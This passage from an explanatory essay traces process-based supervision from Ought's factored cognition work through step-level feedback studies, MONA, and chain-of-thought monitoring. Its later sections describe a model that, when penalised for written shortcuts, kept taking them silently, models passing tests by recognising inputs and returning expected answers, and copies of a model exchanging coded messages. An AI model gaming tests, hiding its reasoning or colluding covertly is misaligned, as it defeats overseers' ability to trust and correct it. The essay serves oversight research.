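This was a new form of the factored cognition bet. Ought wrote that the fundamental problem in building a system people can trust for its process is to reduce long tasks to short ones that make sense independently. It also conceded that the history of machine learning favoured training systems as a whole, since such systems had replaced ones with carefully designed parts in vision and language. Developers can almost always improve a system on any single measure by training all its parts together, but the parts then stop having separate meanings that a person could check. In 2022 Ought still thought either approach could win.

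A small circle of people supported the idea. According to *Thoughts on Process-Based Supervision*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, discussed the idea in an essay that cited Stuhlmüller and Byun, and said he had got it mainly from Christiano.

The first experiments used mathematics, where people can check both the steps and the answer. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained models on school-level problems. Rewarding only the final answer produced about as many correct answers as supervising the steps, and needed less labelling. Among solutions with the right answer, their best system reduced the share with faulty reasoning from the previous best of 14.0% to 3.4%. They found that reducing these errors required feedback on the steps or a learned substitute for it. Geoffrey Irving, who had argued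 in 2019 for experiments with people, was a co-author.

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, used harder problems. People labelled about 800,000 steps as right or wrong, and a model learned to predict those labels. It then scored many attempted solutions to each new problem by multiplying the estimated probabilities that each step was right, and picked the attempt with the highest score. This method picked a correct solution for 78% of the test problems, compared with 72% for a model that had learned only from final answers. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* suggested that the approach might be safer and more capable, but noted that nobody knew how far the result would extend beyond mathematics.

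Neither study tested factored cognition, because the people who labelled a step could read the problem and everything before that step. Ought's judges at depth 2 saw only one step of an argument. The results show that checking steps can help when the checker has the full context. Process supervision could therefore succeed even if the factored cognition hypothesis is false.

Since then, developers have trained reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, largely on outcomes. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives some reasons. The company had tried scoring individual steps but found that the benefits did not justify the extra computation. Steps in general reasoning were hard to define and hard to check, and the model in training could learn to exploit flaws in the model that scored them. Ought had earlier struggled to define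 and check steps in its claim trees.

Researchers are still studying a narrower version of the idea, now also called MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"). An overseer scores each action when the model takes it, based on how good it looks given its likely long-term effects, and later events can't change that score. The model therefore gets no reward for setting up a trick that would work ten steps later, unless the overseer approves of the set-up. But it also gets no reward for an excellent plan that the overseer doesn't understand. MONA restricts how rewards flow between steps and does not require separate workers, or workers who lack context.

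### Penalising reasoning and checking subtasks

Reasoning models write their steps down, but supervising the process by penalising bad steps can lead a model to stop mentioning them. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

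The penalty backfired because a single model can change its written reasoning without changing what it does. Suppose a model has to fix a program and writes down a plan to pass the test by recognising the test's input and returning the expected answer. The trainers penalise the model for it. Training can then reduce the penalty by making the model stop cheating or by making it stop writing about cheating, and the trainers see the same improvement either way.

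Lightman and colleagues mostly avoided this problem because they used step scores to choose among finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them. Developers can likewise check a model's reasoning for signs of trouble without training on what they find. Both approaches are still process supervision in the sense that they check the steps, but they give up on using the steps as a reward.

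Splitting the same job into separate subtasks makes later steps depend on the written text. One worker reads the bug report and describes what the function should do, a second writes the function from that description, and a third runs the test. The second worker never sees the test, so it can return the expected answer only if the first worker includes it in the description, where an overseer can find it. If the trainers penalise descriptions that contain test answers, leaving the answer out also prevents the cheating, because the second worker has no other source for it.

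Stuhlmüller gave this as a main reason for isolating steps from the larger context. He wanted reasoning to be legible, complete and causally responsible for the conclusion, and he saw isolation as a way to "enforce completeness and causal responsibility". A single model's chain of thought doesn't guarantee either, because the model may have reached its answer through reasoning it didn't write down.

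This protection is limited because each worker can still reason unseen within its own subtask, and larger subtasks can leave more reasoning hidden. Ought argued that small models with little memory have less room to hide things. A worker that spends the equivalent of a day on its subtask has far more room than one that spends 15 minutes, and current models make longer subtasks attractive. Copies of one model might also send each other coded messages.

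Training matters as much as isolation. If developers reward all the workers together for the final result, the workers' messages can drift until they work well for the models but no longer mean what they appear to mean. To prevent this, someone has to judge each subtask separately and accept some loss of performance. A person, or a model the person trusts, must therefore be able to judge each subtask without seeing the rest. Ought had not found a reliable way to produce such subtasks when it stopped its experiments in 2019.
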